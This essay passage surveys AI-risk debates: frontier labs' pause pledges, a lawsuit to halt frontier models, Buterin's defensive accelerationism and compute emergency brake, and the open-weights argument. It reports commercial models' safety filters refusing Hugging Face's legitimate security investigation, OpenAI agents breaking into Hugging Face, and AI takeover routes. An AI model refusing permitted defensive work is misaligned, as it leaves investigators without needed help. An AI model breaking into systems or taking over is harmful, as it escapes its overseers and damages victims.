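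Altman set fewer conditions. He told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing down, and said publicly that he would welcome federal safety standards but that the company need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. A few days earlier, OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory rules, including evaluations that a model must pass before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Hassabis had said in an interview at Davos in January that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. In September, Musk posted "Dario is right".

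Anthropic has since decided unilaterally to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and to delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a new generation takes four months, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 12%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by at most 50% to 75%. The difference is a fair measure of how much more Amodei would do if his competitors had to do it too.

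### More speed and more money

Critics have long said that a careful company speeds up the AI race by joining it. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that his strategy works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz is more critical, concluding that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, which does more harm than good if even the best practices are inadequate.

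Whether the bargain is bad depends on how much the careful company's entry speeds up AI development and how much its example reduces the risk, and nobody has measured either. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 20% without the company, each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, and the company's example removes a quarter. If its entry brings superintelligence forward by two years, the risk becomes 20% ÷ 0.9² × 0.75, or 18.5%, which is slightly safer. If its entry brings superintelligence forward by three years, the risk is 20.6%, and the company should have stayed out.

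Amodei can reply that the years lost so far mattered little because there was nothing useful to study. That defends Anthropic's past better than its present, since by his own account the useful years have now begun, and a race shortens those too. He also admits that a company can raise other companies' standards without being in the lead, though less powerfully. Anthropic could therefore keep some of its influence while speeding up the race less.

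The other worry is that financial pressure will lead companies to weaken their conditional commitments, which they make to themselves and can rewrite. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a 2023 pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate, arguing that stopping while others carried on would help nobody. Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but he names no test result that would convince him, so outsiders can't tell when that condition has been met.

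He answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or much of its lead, for its mission. Mowshowitz concludes that the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. That seems about right, and such a record is hardly enough to rely on for humanity's future.

A better reply is that several companies now ask for rules they could not rewrite. They first agreed to voluntary ones. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six AI companies signed on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By December Congress had three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models, according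 to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Amodei wants federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, and says that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted to look responsible would probably not ask for that.

### Warnings as advertising

In the autumn of 2026, Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, made a charge similar to Seymour's, that talk of extinction flatters the product. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that a warning can be sincere and still sell, and it does not accuse anyone of lying. Investors have put enormous sums into AI and need it to be the most powerful technology in history. Serazio jokes that if it can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails.

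Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry itself imposed the extinction story on the public. He says journalists repeat the fears of people like Coxon and Hubinger because they assume that whoever makes the technology must know best. He would rather challenge that framing than argue over how likely extinction is.

Serazio counts warnings as part of the sales pitch whether or not anyone intends them that way, which makes his claim hard to refute. Ball's claim is about history, and his own article contains much of the evidence against it. Several prominent people who gave warnings did not need the public to buy a chatbot. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, and Stephen Hawking was giving similar warnings. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and has since called Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "not unreasonable".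 Bengio and Russell, who signed the 2023 letter, are university professors.

The fear of AI can't simply be a sales pitch if people with no AI products to sell voiced it first. Academics can have other motives, such as attention and book sales, and they can all be wrong. If AI executives took the argument from Bostrom and others, their warnings add little independent evidence that it is correct.

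Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when Amodei announced the speed limit. Serazio could say this shows that caution sells, but investors may equally have thought that 14 days would cost almost nothing, or that a law would slow competitors more. One morning's prices aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

### The warnings in court

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Swenson reports that the plaintiffs cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own acknowledgements that AI could someday destroy humanity. The plaintiffs also attack the premise that somebody will build the technology anyway, writing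 that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products, "much less ones that could kill us all", as inevitable.

The suit relies on California's unfair competition law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence. The plaintiffs allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computers. They also say they have had to divert resources from other work, which matters because private parties can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. As of the day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

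An executive's warning may help show that a company knew of a danger, but it doesn't show that building the model broke the law, and a judge might well regard a halt to a whole industry as a matter for legislators. Even an unsuccessful suit could change what executives say. Plaintiffs can quote a company's admissions of risk, so lawyers now have a reason to recommend silence. Amodei's proposed legislation would start with mandatory risk assessments, which would make it harder for companies to stay silent.

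## Defensive accelerationism

Amodei and Altman want laws, but their plans still depend on a few well-run companies building dangerous systems first and handling them well. Vitalik Buterin distrusts such plans. He co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared record that many computers maintain without a central owner). In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he complained that too many plans to save the world involve giving "a small group of people extreme and opaque power". His example was OpenAI's board, which had dismissed Altman ten days earlier. He proposed defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, in which engineers hurry to build technologies that protect people, so that safety does not depend on good people being in charge.

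Buterin shares much of e/acc's outlook. He points to a chart of life expectancy on which both world wars are visible but look small beside a century of gains from food, sanitation and medicine. He concludes that delaying technology in general by even a decade would do enormous harm. But he fears that a superintelligence could kill everyone, or keep people as something like pets. He also thinks people can choose which technologies come first. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap after decades of deliberate funding. Society Speaks' *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) features a podcast debate between Buterin and Guillaume Verdon, the man behind the BasedBeffJezos account, on whether anyone can steer AI in this way.

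### Two tests for a technology

The "d" in d/acc stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others. The other words describe which ones to favour, namely those that make it easier to protect people than to harm them and that spread power rather than concentrate it. Buterin's follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), describes what happens to people who give up one part of the idea.

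| What they give up | What they are left with | Buterin's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | A decentralised e/acc in which everyone builds everything | Attack stays easy, so catastrophe is a constant risk, and somebody can pose as a protector and stay in power |
| Decentralisation | Safety through central control | The centre can itself be the danger |
| Acceleration | Slower technology or a shrinking economy | Delay is costly, and whoever cheats gets ahead |

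He thinks the two tests support each other, because free government does best where defence is easy. Mountains protected the Swiss and the peoples of Zomia, the highlands of South-East Asia, who long lived outside any state. On the open Eurasian steppe, conquest was easy and freedom rare. The history is selective, since Afghanistan is also mountainous but isn't free, but a narrower version of the claim is convincing. Secure computers give governments less reason to spy on people to catch hackers, and quick access to vaccines gives them less reason to order people to stay at home.

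The "differential" part dates from 2002, when Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in a paper on existential risks. He argued that people will probably build any feasible technology with large commercial potential, so policy can mostly affect the speed and order of development. He wanted to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons to exist before many independent powers had the weapons. In 2022, Oxford researchers led by Jonas Sandbrink turned this into a principle for governments, which could favour safety features, defences and less risky substitutes.

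Buterin credits this literature and adds the test about power, which can change the answer. Bostrom has described, without endorsing, a world in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" that uploads video and sound for machines to check. If such a system stopped every bioterrorist, it would pass a test that looked only at defence, but Buterin treats it as a warning.

### Four fields of defence

Buterin sorts defences into physical, biological, cyber and information defence. The last two differ in how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Nearly everyone agrees that someone emptying a stranger's bank account is an attacker, but reasonable people often disagree about who is spreading misinformation.

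In biology, one of his favourite technologies is indoor air filtration. A fan pushes air through a filter that traps particles, so people in the room breathe in less of any airborne virus, including one that nobody has identified. The 2025 essay describes a hypothetical pandemic in 2042, when filters are already widespread. Pocket air testers receive a software update that lets them detect the new virus. People wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak is over in two months, although only 60% of people follow the advice.

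Some invented numbers show how that could work. Suppose each infected person would normally infect four others, filtration halves this, and anyone who follows the advice avoids nine tenths of the infections they would otherwise pass on. The number of new infections per case is then

4 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.92

Because this is below 1, the outbreak shrinks. Without the filters the number would be 1.84, and the virus would spread.

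Cyber defence includes cryptography such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing anything else. A website that wants to keep out bots might now ask users for identity documents, which thieves can then steal from the site. But a digital passport carries a government's cryptographic signature, so the owner's phone can use a zero-knowledge proof to prove to the website that it holds a validly signed passport from a certain country, without revealing whose it is. The phone can also compute a code that is always the same for that passport on that website, so nobody can use the same passport to register twice.

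For physical defence, Buterin thinks people underrate sturdy infrastructure compared with missile shields, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. He cites Starlink, which kept Ukraine online during the war. Its terminals connect directly to satellites, so an army can't cut them off by bombing local cables and masts. Starlink does well on defence but poorly on spreading power, since a single company owns the satellites and can refuse service. Solar panels with batteries, which he mentions in 2025, do well on both defence and spreading power.

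His example of information defence is Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) that lets users attach corrections to posts. An algorithm estimates how much of a note's support comes from raters who usually agree with each other, discounts that support, and publishes the note only if enough remains. Under a simple majority vote, the larger political side would correct the smaller one. With the algorithm, a note with 1,000 supporters from one side can go unpublished while a note with 200 from both is published.

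### When an attack gets cheaper

Defensive technologies matter most when AI makes attacks cheaper. Suppose 10,000 organisations use the same accounting program, and a criminal who finds a flaw in it can break into any that have not installed a repair, making $800 from each after expenses.

| | Before AI | AI helps only the attacker | AI helps both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of finding a flaw | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
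| Organisations without the repair | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Takings from break-ins | $800,000 | $800,000 | $8,000 |
| Attacker's profit | −$200,000 | +$790,000 | −$2,000 |

In the last column, the program's maker uses the same AI to find the flaw first, and automatic updates deliver the repair to all but ten customers. The attacker's tools are as good as before, but the attack is no longer profitable. If the maker spends $10,000 finding the flaw and $200,000 writing and distributing the repair, and each break-in would have cost its victim $20,000, then $210,000 of defence prevents $20 million of damage.

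The example also shows how much harder defence becomes. Before AI, the attack lost money as long as fewer than 1,250 organisations lacked the repair. Once finding a flaw is a hundred times cheaper, 13 are enough to make it profitable. To prevent that, the maker has to get the repair to almost 99.9% of its customers, up from 87.5%. Even that protects only against criminals who want money, because a hostile state that wants to shut down a particular hospital needs only that hospital to be behind on its updates.

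People often object to d/acc that defenders must protect everything while an attacker needs only one gap. This is largely true of computers but much less true of epidemics, because a virus needs a long chain of infections to spread. That is why the outbreak in the 2042 example shrinks even though four people in ten ignore the advice. An attacker could still design a more contagious virus. If each case would normally infect eight people instead of four, the same defences leave 1.84 new infections per case, and the outbreak grows.

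Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has written about Buterin's ideas, compares this sort of protection to the fire code. In a passage quoted in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future* (nescio13, 2026), he observes that societies deal with fire by changing the surrounding world, through building materials, surveillance and institutions, rather than by making matches "safe". They do so at considerable expense and to the annoyance of many. The comparison supports Buterin on what to build, but it fits poorly with his hope of building it without much central authority, because fire codes depend on inspectors who can close a building.

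Kapoor and Narayanan want similar defences, but Buterin takes superintelligence seriously enough to want a way to switch off most of the world's AI.

### An emergency brake

Buterin found the criticism from the AI safety community most compelling. These critics argued that people could build all these defences if strong AI were fifty years away, but that AGI might come in three years and superintelligence three years after that, so somebody also had to slow down the dangerous technologies. In his 2025 essay, Buterin therefore considers what rules he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence perhaps five years away.

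Buterin is wary of regulation. California's SB 1047, a failed 2024 bill on AI safety, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model nearly as good as the best for about $6 million. Governments also tend to exempt their militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

He starts with legal liability, which he would prefer to place on users, because companies would then compete to sell tools that do what the user intends and nothing else. Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, so he would also accept liability for the companies that build or host AI. His most unusual suggestion is to hold people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Under such a rule, Hugging Face would have had to pay if OpenAI's agents had used its computers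 to cause a catastrophe, even though it was itself a victim. The rule would give every company with a data centre, and every insurer, a strong reason to care about security, though it seems harsh.

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by roughly 90–99% for one or two years. Manufacturers would build a special chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into laptops. To keep running, each machine would need new cryptographic signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work on every machine, so no government could quietly exempt its army from a shutdown.

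A pause of this length is meant to allow time to build defences. Buterin thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" could easily achieve as much as a century of complacent work. He calls both liability and the pause temporary stopgaps, because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. Bostrom, too, would move quickly towards AGI and keep a pause available for the critical moment.

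Buterin wants faster progress in most technologies and a way to halt the most dangerous one, though he doesn't want to halt it yet. In March 2026 he opposed Senator Sanders's call to stop building AI data centres and said that the ability to cut computing by 90–99% would be better, according to Anushka Basu's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI* (2026). Someone who wants every AI company to stop today would disagree with him about timing, and so would Verdon's followers, but for opposite reasons.

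The brake's first problem is how long it would take to install. If the world's stock of AI computing doubles every year, nobody scraps old chips, and every new industrial chip carries the lock from January 2027, unlocked chips would still make up half the stock a year later and a quarter after two years. The brake could not stop 90% of the world's AI computing until the spring of 2030, or 99% until the second half of 2033. Governments could close older data centres by ordinary inspection, but that brings back the exemptions Buterin wants to avoid. Buterin's plan is meant for a world where superintelligence might be five years away, so this delay leaves little time for negotiation.

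The lack of exemptions would also cut off useful services, such as a hospital's AI for reading scans, and the more the economy depends on AI, the harder it would be for anyone to order a shutdown. Since all three signatures are necessary, any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI by withholding its own. This gives central bodies a great deal of power, which sits uneasily with a philosophy that favours decentralisation. However, they could use that power only to stop AI, not to build a superintelligence of their own.

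A critic on social media called the proposal naive without military enforcement. According to Coinlive, Buterin agreed that it would be daunting, but said the same was true of almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI. In 2023 he asked his followers on several platforms whether they would rather have one organisation control highly advanced AI with a ten-year head start or have everybody wait ten years. The organisations he named included companies, governments and international bodies, and a majority chose the delay in all nine polls. His followers probably dislike central control more than most people do, so the polls are weak evidence of what the wider public prefers.

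### Can defence keep up?

Many protective tools also help attackers. Ukraine's army uses Starlink to direct drones, and an AI that finds software flaws is equally useful for repairing them and for breaking in. Buterin replies that the distinction between defensive and offensive tools is still useful, just as freedom is a useful idea even though people disagree about which policies increase it. This answer works well when a tool's purpose is clear, as with an air filter or a missile, but it is less helpful with general-purpose AI, which may be the most important dual-use tool. In the accounting example, both sides had the same AI, and the outcome depended on who found the flaw first and how fast the repair spread.

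A defence can also lose its advantage. Cryptography has long been the best case for Buterin's view, since anyone can encrypt a message with little computation, while breaking the encryption takes an enormous amount. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that in December eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, joined the US government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. US agencies had also issued a statement on recent advances in cryptography. Many blockchains and zero-knowledge proofs rely on the older mathematics, so d/acc's own tools also need replacing, and although defenders have a replacement, everyone has to install it.

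In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Buterin argued that attackers can have the advantage in one field without causing disaster, because strong defences elsewhere can compensate. That may be true of conventional war, where one kind of weapon can often block another. But it's hard to see how strength in one of his own four fields would make up for weakness in another, since securing computers, for example, doesn't stop a disease from spreading.

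Superintelligence is the hardest case. The 2025 essay lists three ways an AI might take over the world: hacking computers, releasing a plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another. Cyber, biological and information defence each address one of them. But a human wrote the list, and a far more intelligent AI might find a fourth way. Buterin doesn't expect ordinary defences to work for ever. He wrote in 2023 that people using tools by hand could not match an AI that thinks a thousand times faster.

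Some people hope instead that many competing AIs would keep one another in check. Buterin doubts that this would be stable, partly because of what happened with Ethereum. The network relied heavily on one popular piece of software, and markets did not correct this on their own. Its community had to work hard to cut that software's share of the network from above 70% to below 45%. If one AI could improve itself quickly, there might be no time for that kind of effort.

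His long-term answer is for people to merge with AI. Developers would build tools rather than independent agents, then connect them more closely to people through devices such as brain–computer interfaces, until any superintelligence is partly human. This would preserve human control in a fairly literal sense. But it depends on surgery, clinical trials and public acceptance, which are all slow, while AI companies release new models every few months. If superintelligence comes within five years, safety would depend mostly on the emergency brake.

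Buterin returned to the subject on 28 November 2026 in *Contra Scott on SURA*, a reply to Scott Alexander. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the idea that people who think their AI company is being reckless should resign and publicly explain why. Alexander opposes it because he wants to keep open what he calls "plan C". Under plan C, the companies most concerned with alignment would race ahead, use their lead to make their AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up.

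Buterin answers with an old idea of Alexander's own, that logical debate is an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, while a punch works equally well for anyone. Every group racing for a lead in AI thinks it is the good group, but the lead, like a punch, works just as well for those who are mistaken. Buterin sees little practical difference between plan C and openly nationalist calls for America to win.

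Alexander responds that he would much prefer a pause that everyone agrees to, governments included (quoted in part in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, 2026). His second choice is a pause among the most careful companies, and he accepts that even this might fail. The disagreement is therefore about what to do if bargaining fails. *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Buterin's alternatives include spreading defensive capacity more widely and splitting up model weights, presumably so that no single organisation can run the model alone. Splitting the weights would need the same cooperation that had just broken down. But a country can filter its air and repair its software whatever its rivals do, and would benefit from these defences even if superintelligence never came.

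### Who pays for protection

Installing a filter in a school protects families who never enter the building and don't pay for it, so companies tend to build too little protection. Buterin says that maximising profit will not automatically produce the right technologies. Nielsen's *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) points out that Buterin had not said which changes to markets would produce them.

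The 2025 essay gives more of an answer. Buterin has long worked on quadratic funding, in which a pool of money tops up small donations. The amount each project receives depends on the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, so many small donations count for far more than one large donation of the same total. If 100 people give $1 each, the project scores (100 × √1)² = 10,000, compared with (√100)² = 100 if one person gives $100.

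Quadratic funding rewards projects that are good at publicity, so obscure software that thousands of programs depend on may get nothing. In Buterin's newer scheme, deep funding, jurors answer narrower questions, such as which of two components contributed more to a program and by how much. AI models fill in the comparisons that the jurors don't have time to make, and the models that best match the jurors' answers get the most weight. Buterin prefers narrow questions because people are bad at broad ones. In one well-known study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000.

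These are clever ways to divide money, but someone still has to provide it. Rich donors can pay for vaccine research, but clean air in every school and office in a country would probably take taxes or building rules.

So far, d/acc supporters have mostly funded early research and new companies. In 2021, a windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a cryptocurrency, funded two organisations, CryptoRelief and Balvi. CryptoRelief began with India's Covid emergency and moved into medical research. Balvi funds work on airborne disease, including the vaccine projects RaDVaC and PopVax, cheap tests, and EPIWATCH, which searches public data for early signs of epidemics. The start-up investor Entrepreneur First created def/acc, a programme for founders, which 80,000 Hours advertised with its Buterin interview. In November 2024, Ethereum's developer conference held a day-long summit on d/acc, where Buterin gave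 a short talk, *The d/acc Vision* (2024).

By January 2025 Buterin could cite progress on open-source vaccines and the use of zero-knowledge proofs in government identity systems. He also admitted that the leading projects in most of the fields he promotes were proprietary, which he thinks makes the public trust them less. Balvi funds only open-source work. This policy is easy to defend for vaccines, since a published recipe will help many more people than it endangers. It is much harder to say whether the same is true of publishing the weights of a powerful AI model.

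## Open models as a safety measure

An AI model's weights are the numbers that developers adjust in training, billions of them in a large model. When a company keeps the weights private, customers send requests to its computers, so it can monitor those requests, ban customers or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately and modify it. Few developers also publish the training data, so "open" models are less open than open-source software, where anyone can read the whole program.

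Mozilla's 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* concedes that bad actors can abuse open models, but replies that the same is true of proprietary ones. It calls the belief that only tight private control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". The 1,821 signatories include LeCun, Narayanan and Joy Buolamwini, who studies bias in face recognition. They also include Anjney Midha of Andreessen's investment firm and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who would disagree with each other on most other questions about AI.

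### Four arguments for publishing weights

One argument for open models is that more people can test them for vulnerabilities, which an open community can then mitigate. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument to a Senate committee (LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*). Some research also requires open models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, give the example of a team that needed a model without safety filters to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech. They add that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat the experiments done on them.

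The comparison with software works better for finding faults than for repairing them. Nobody can read a model's weights and correct a fault in them the way a programmer can with a line of code. A developer who manages to fix an open model also can't make anyone replace the old copies.

Open models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the security team had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent the logs to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The team finished in hours what would usually have taken days, and the stolen credentials in the logs stayed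 on Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face earns its money from open models, but it said this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial ones. As an AI company, it also has its own experts and hardware, so a hospital that needs years to replace its software could hardly have done the same.

LeCun cares most about monopoly. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future controlled by a few* reports that in 2023 he described control of AI by a few companies as the most dangerous outcome he could imagine. At the United Nations in June 2026, he argued that people will soon get nearly all their information through AI, and that letting a few American and Chinese companies control it would endanger democracy and cultural diversity. *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and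 Jamaica agreed. Most countries can't afford to train a leading model, but many could adapt an open one.

The market is concentrated. Three providers account for about 88% of the AI that American businesses use through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, a company that campaigns for open weights. But open models do little about concentration among chipmakers, as Kapoor and colleagues concede, and a country with free weights but no chips still depends on chip suppliers.

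The remaining argument is that open models reduce dependence on one firm. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable. Foreign businesses that relied on them had to find alternatives. A company can also go bankrupt, suffer a break-in or change a model without warning, but it can't take back weights a customer has already downloaded.

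More than 200 companies made a similar point in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open models. They wrote that closed models are "not inherently safe", since attackers can breach them too (quoted in Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Users gain this protection only if they choose different models. If most of them download the same one, they share its flaws, much as computers around the world shared the Meltdown and Spectre flaws because they used the same few processor designs.

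### Marginal risk, step by step

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step method for estimating it because people on both sides of the debate over open models were using different baselines, or none. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

Mozilla publishes Firefox's code, so anyone can read a security fix before the update containing it reaches users. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that helped Hugging Face, to turn such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the result, dated October 2026.

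1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out. Here, criminal groups attack Firefox users who are still waiting for an update.

2. Estimate the existing risk without open models. Skilled attackers could already study repairs by hand, and automated tools for finding software flaws have been around for many years.

3. List the existing defences, such as automatic updates and several layers of security, so that one flaw isn't enough to take over a computer.

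4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Epoch AI's experiment counts as evidence, since it shows that the attack has become cheap.

5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition. Mozilla could deliver repairs sooner after publishing them, and it can run GLM-5.3 as well.

6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Criminals may be less adept than Epoch AI's researchers, and some of them may already have tools that are just as good.

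Some invented numbers make the comparison concrete. Suppose that each group with a working attack harms 50 people a day until the update arrives.

| World | Groups able to attack | Days to build the attack | Days until the update | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No open model | 4 | 8 | 10 | 400 |
| Open model, same defences | 20 | 1 | 10 | 9,000 |
| Open model, faster updates | 20 | 1 | 2 | 1,000 |

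The open model's marginal risk is 8,600 victims per update if nobody adapts, but 600 if Mozilla delivers its repairs faster. The marginal risk also depends on what the open model is compared with. Suppose there were a closed model with the same abilities, and ten of the twenty groups, including the four skilled ones, could get past its safeguards. There would be 4,500 victims without any open model, and publishing weights would add 4,500 more. Open models will therefore seem more dangerous to people who compare them with a world without AI than to people who compare them with imperfectly guarded closed models.

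In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because they knew of no criminals who had succeeded at this with open models and because defenders could use the same tools. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models can run on a phone, users can adapt them to depict a particular person, and defences looked hard to build. The Firefox experiment concerns a slightly different threat from automated searches for flaws, and it was carried out by researchers rather than criminals, but it makes the low rating for cyberattacks look out of date. Kapoor and colleagues had warned that this could happen when models improved.

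The method can miss a gradual rise in risk if people always use the latest open model as the baseline. If ten models in a row each raise the existing risk by 5%, each release looks harmless, but together they raise the risk by 63%. A regulator could guard against this by also comparing the risk after each release with the risk on a fixed date.

Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of, and that they leave out scenarios in which AI takes over. People who fear that AI will escape human control may therefore accept the whole analysis and still oppose open release.

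### What a developer can't take back

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues accepted that open source had mostly been good for software. They argued that some upcoming AI models might be dangerous enough to be exceptions, and looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness. Their argument was largely a forecast at the time.

By July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the safeguards on the latest open models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that they barely hindered the tests. The developer of a closed model can ban a user, improve a filter or withdraw the model. A developer who publishes the weights loses these options permanently, and users can remove the safeguards that remain.

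The permanence of an open release matters more because a model's abilities depend on the tools around it. In one AISI test, models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. If the problem was carrying out a long plan, better software for running agents might get the same weights further next year. A company can retest its closed model whenever such software appears and restrict it if necessary.

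Supporters of openness can reply that any one release, though permanent, has only a temporary effect. If a rival would publish an equally capable model four months later, the first developer has given attackers four extra months. This marginal reasoning is sound, but every developer can use it to justify a release by pointing to the next developer. A rule that bound all developers would remove this excuse, as it would for companies that build frontier models because somebody else would.

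Amodei is the most prominent critic of open release, although he doesn't want to ban it. In a post Anthropic published in July 2026, he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models, as some officials were reportedly considering, would do nothing about criminals. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubts that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He fears that in biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

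In November LeCun accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers "since GPT-2" so that governments would outlaw open models and he would stay in control. In the same attack, LeCun compared Amodei to the Ottoman rulers who banned Arabic printing (Faisal's *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (2026)). Amodei's July post contradicts the claim that he seeks a ban. But Anthropic sells access to closed models, so rules that burden open ones would help its business. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that such rules could amount to regulatory capture (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)).

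Whether open models could pass the tests depends on what the tests require. If they measure what a model can do once somebody has removed its safeguards, a weak open model would pass easily and a very dangerous one would fail. If they require developers to be able to monitor a model's users, no open model would pass, and LeCun would be right about the result.

LeCun's position is less absolute than his posts suggest. He told senators in 2023 that not every model "can or should be open sourced". He and Amodei agree that some models should stay closed, but disagree about how dangerous a model has to be before it is closed and who should decide.

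### Chinese models, some months behind

In 2023, LeCun told senators that open release would help America improve its models faster than adversaries could build on them. At the end of 2026, the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, though they trail the best closed American ones by some months. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as leading examples.

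Estimates of the gap between open and closed models vary with the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis on LessWrong, compares 17 benchmarks and finds a larger gap on those with private questions.

| Source | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |
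| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Developers can train a model on public benchmark questions, deliberately or not, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to general ability. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

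AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models to strengthen their systems before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. This works only if defenders have access to those models and can finish in a few months. Attackers' tools will also be cheap when the gap closes. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable on that test.

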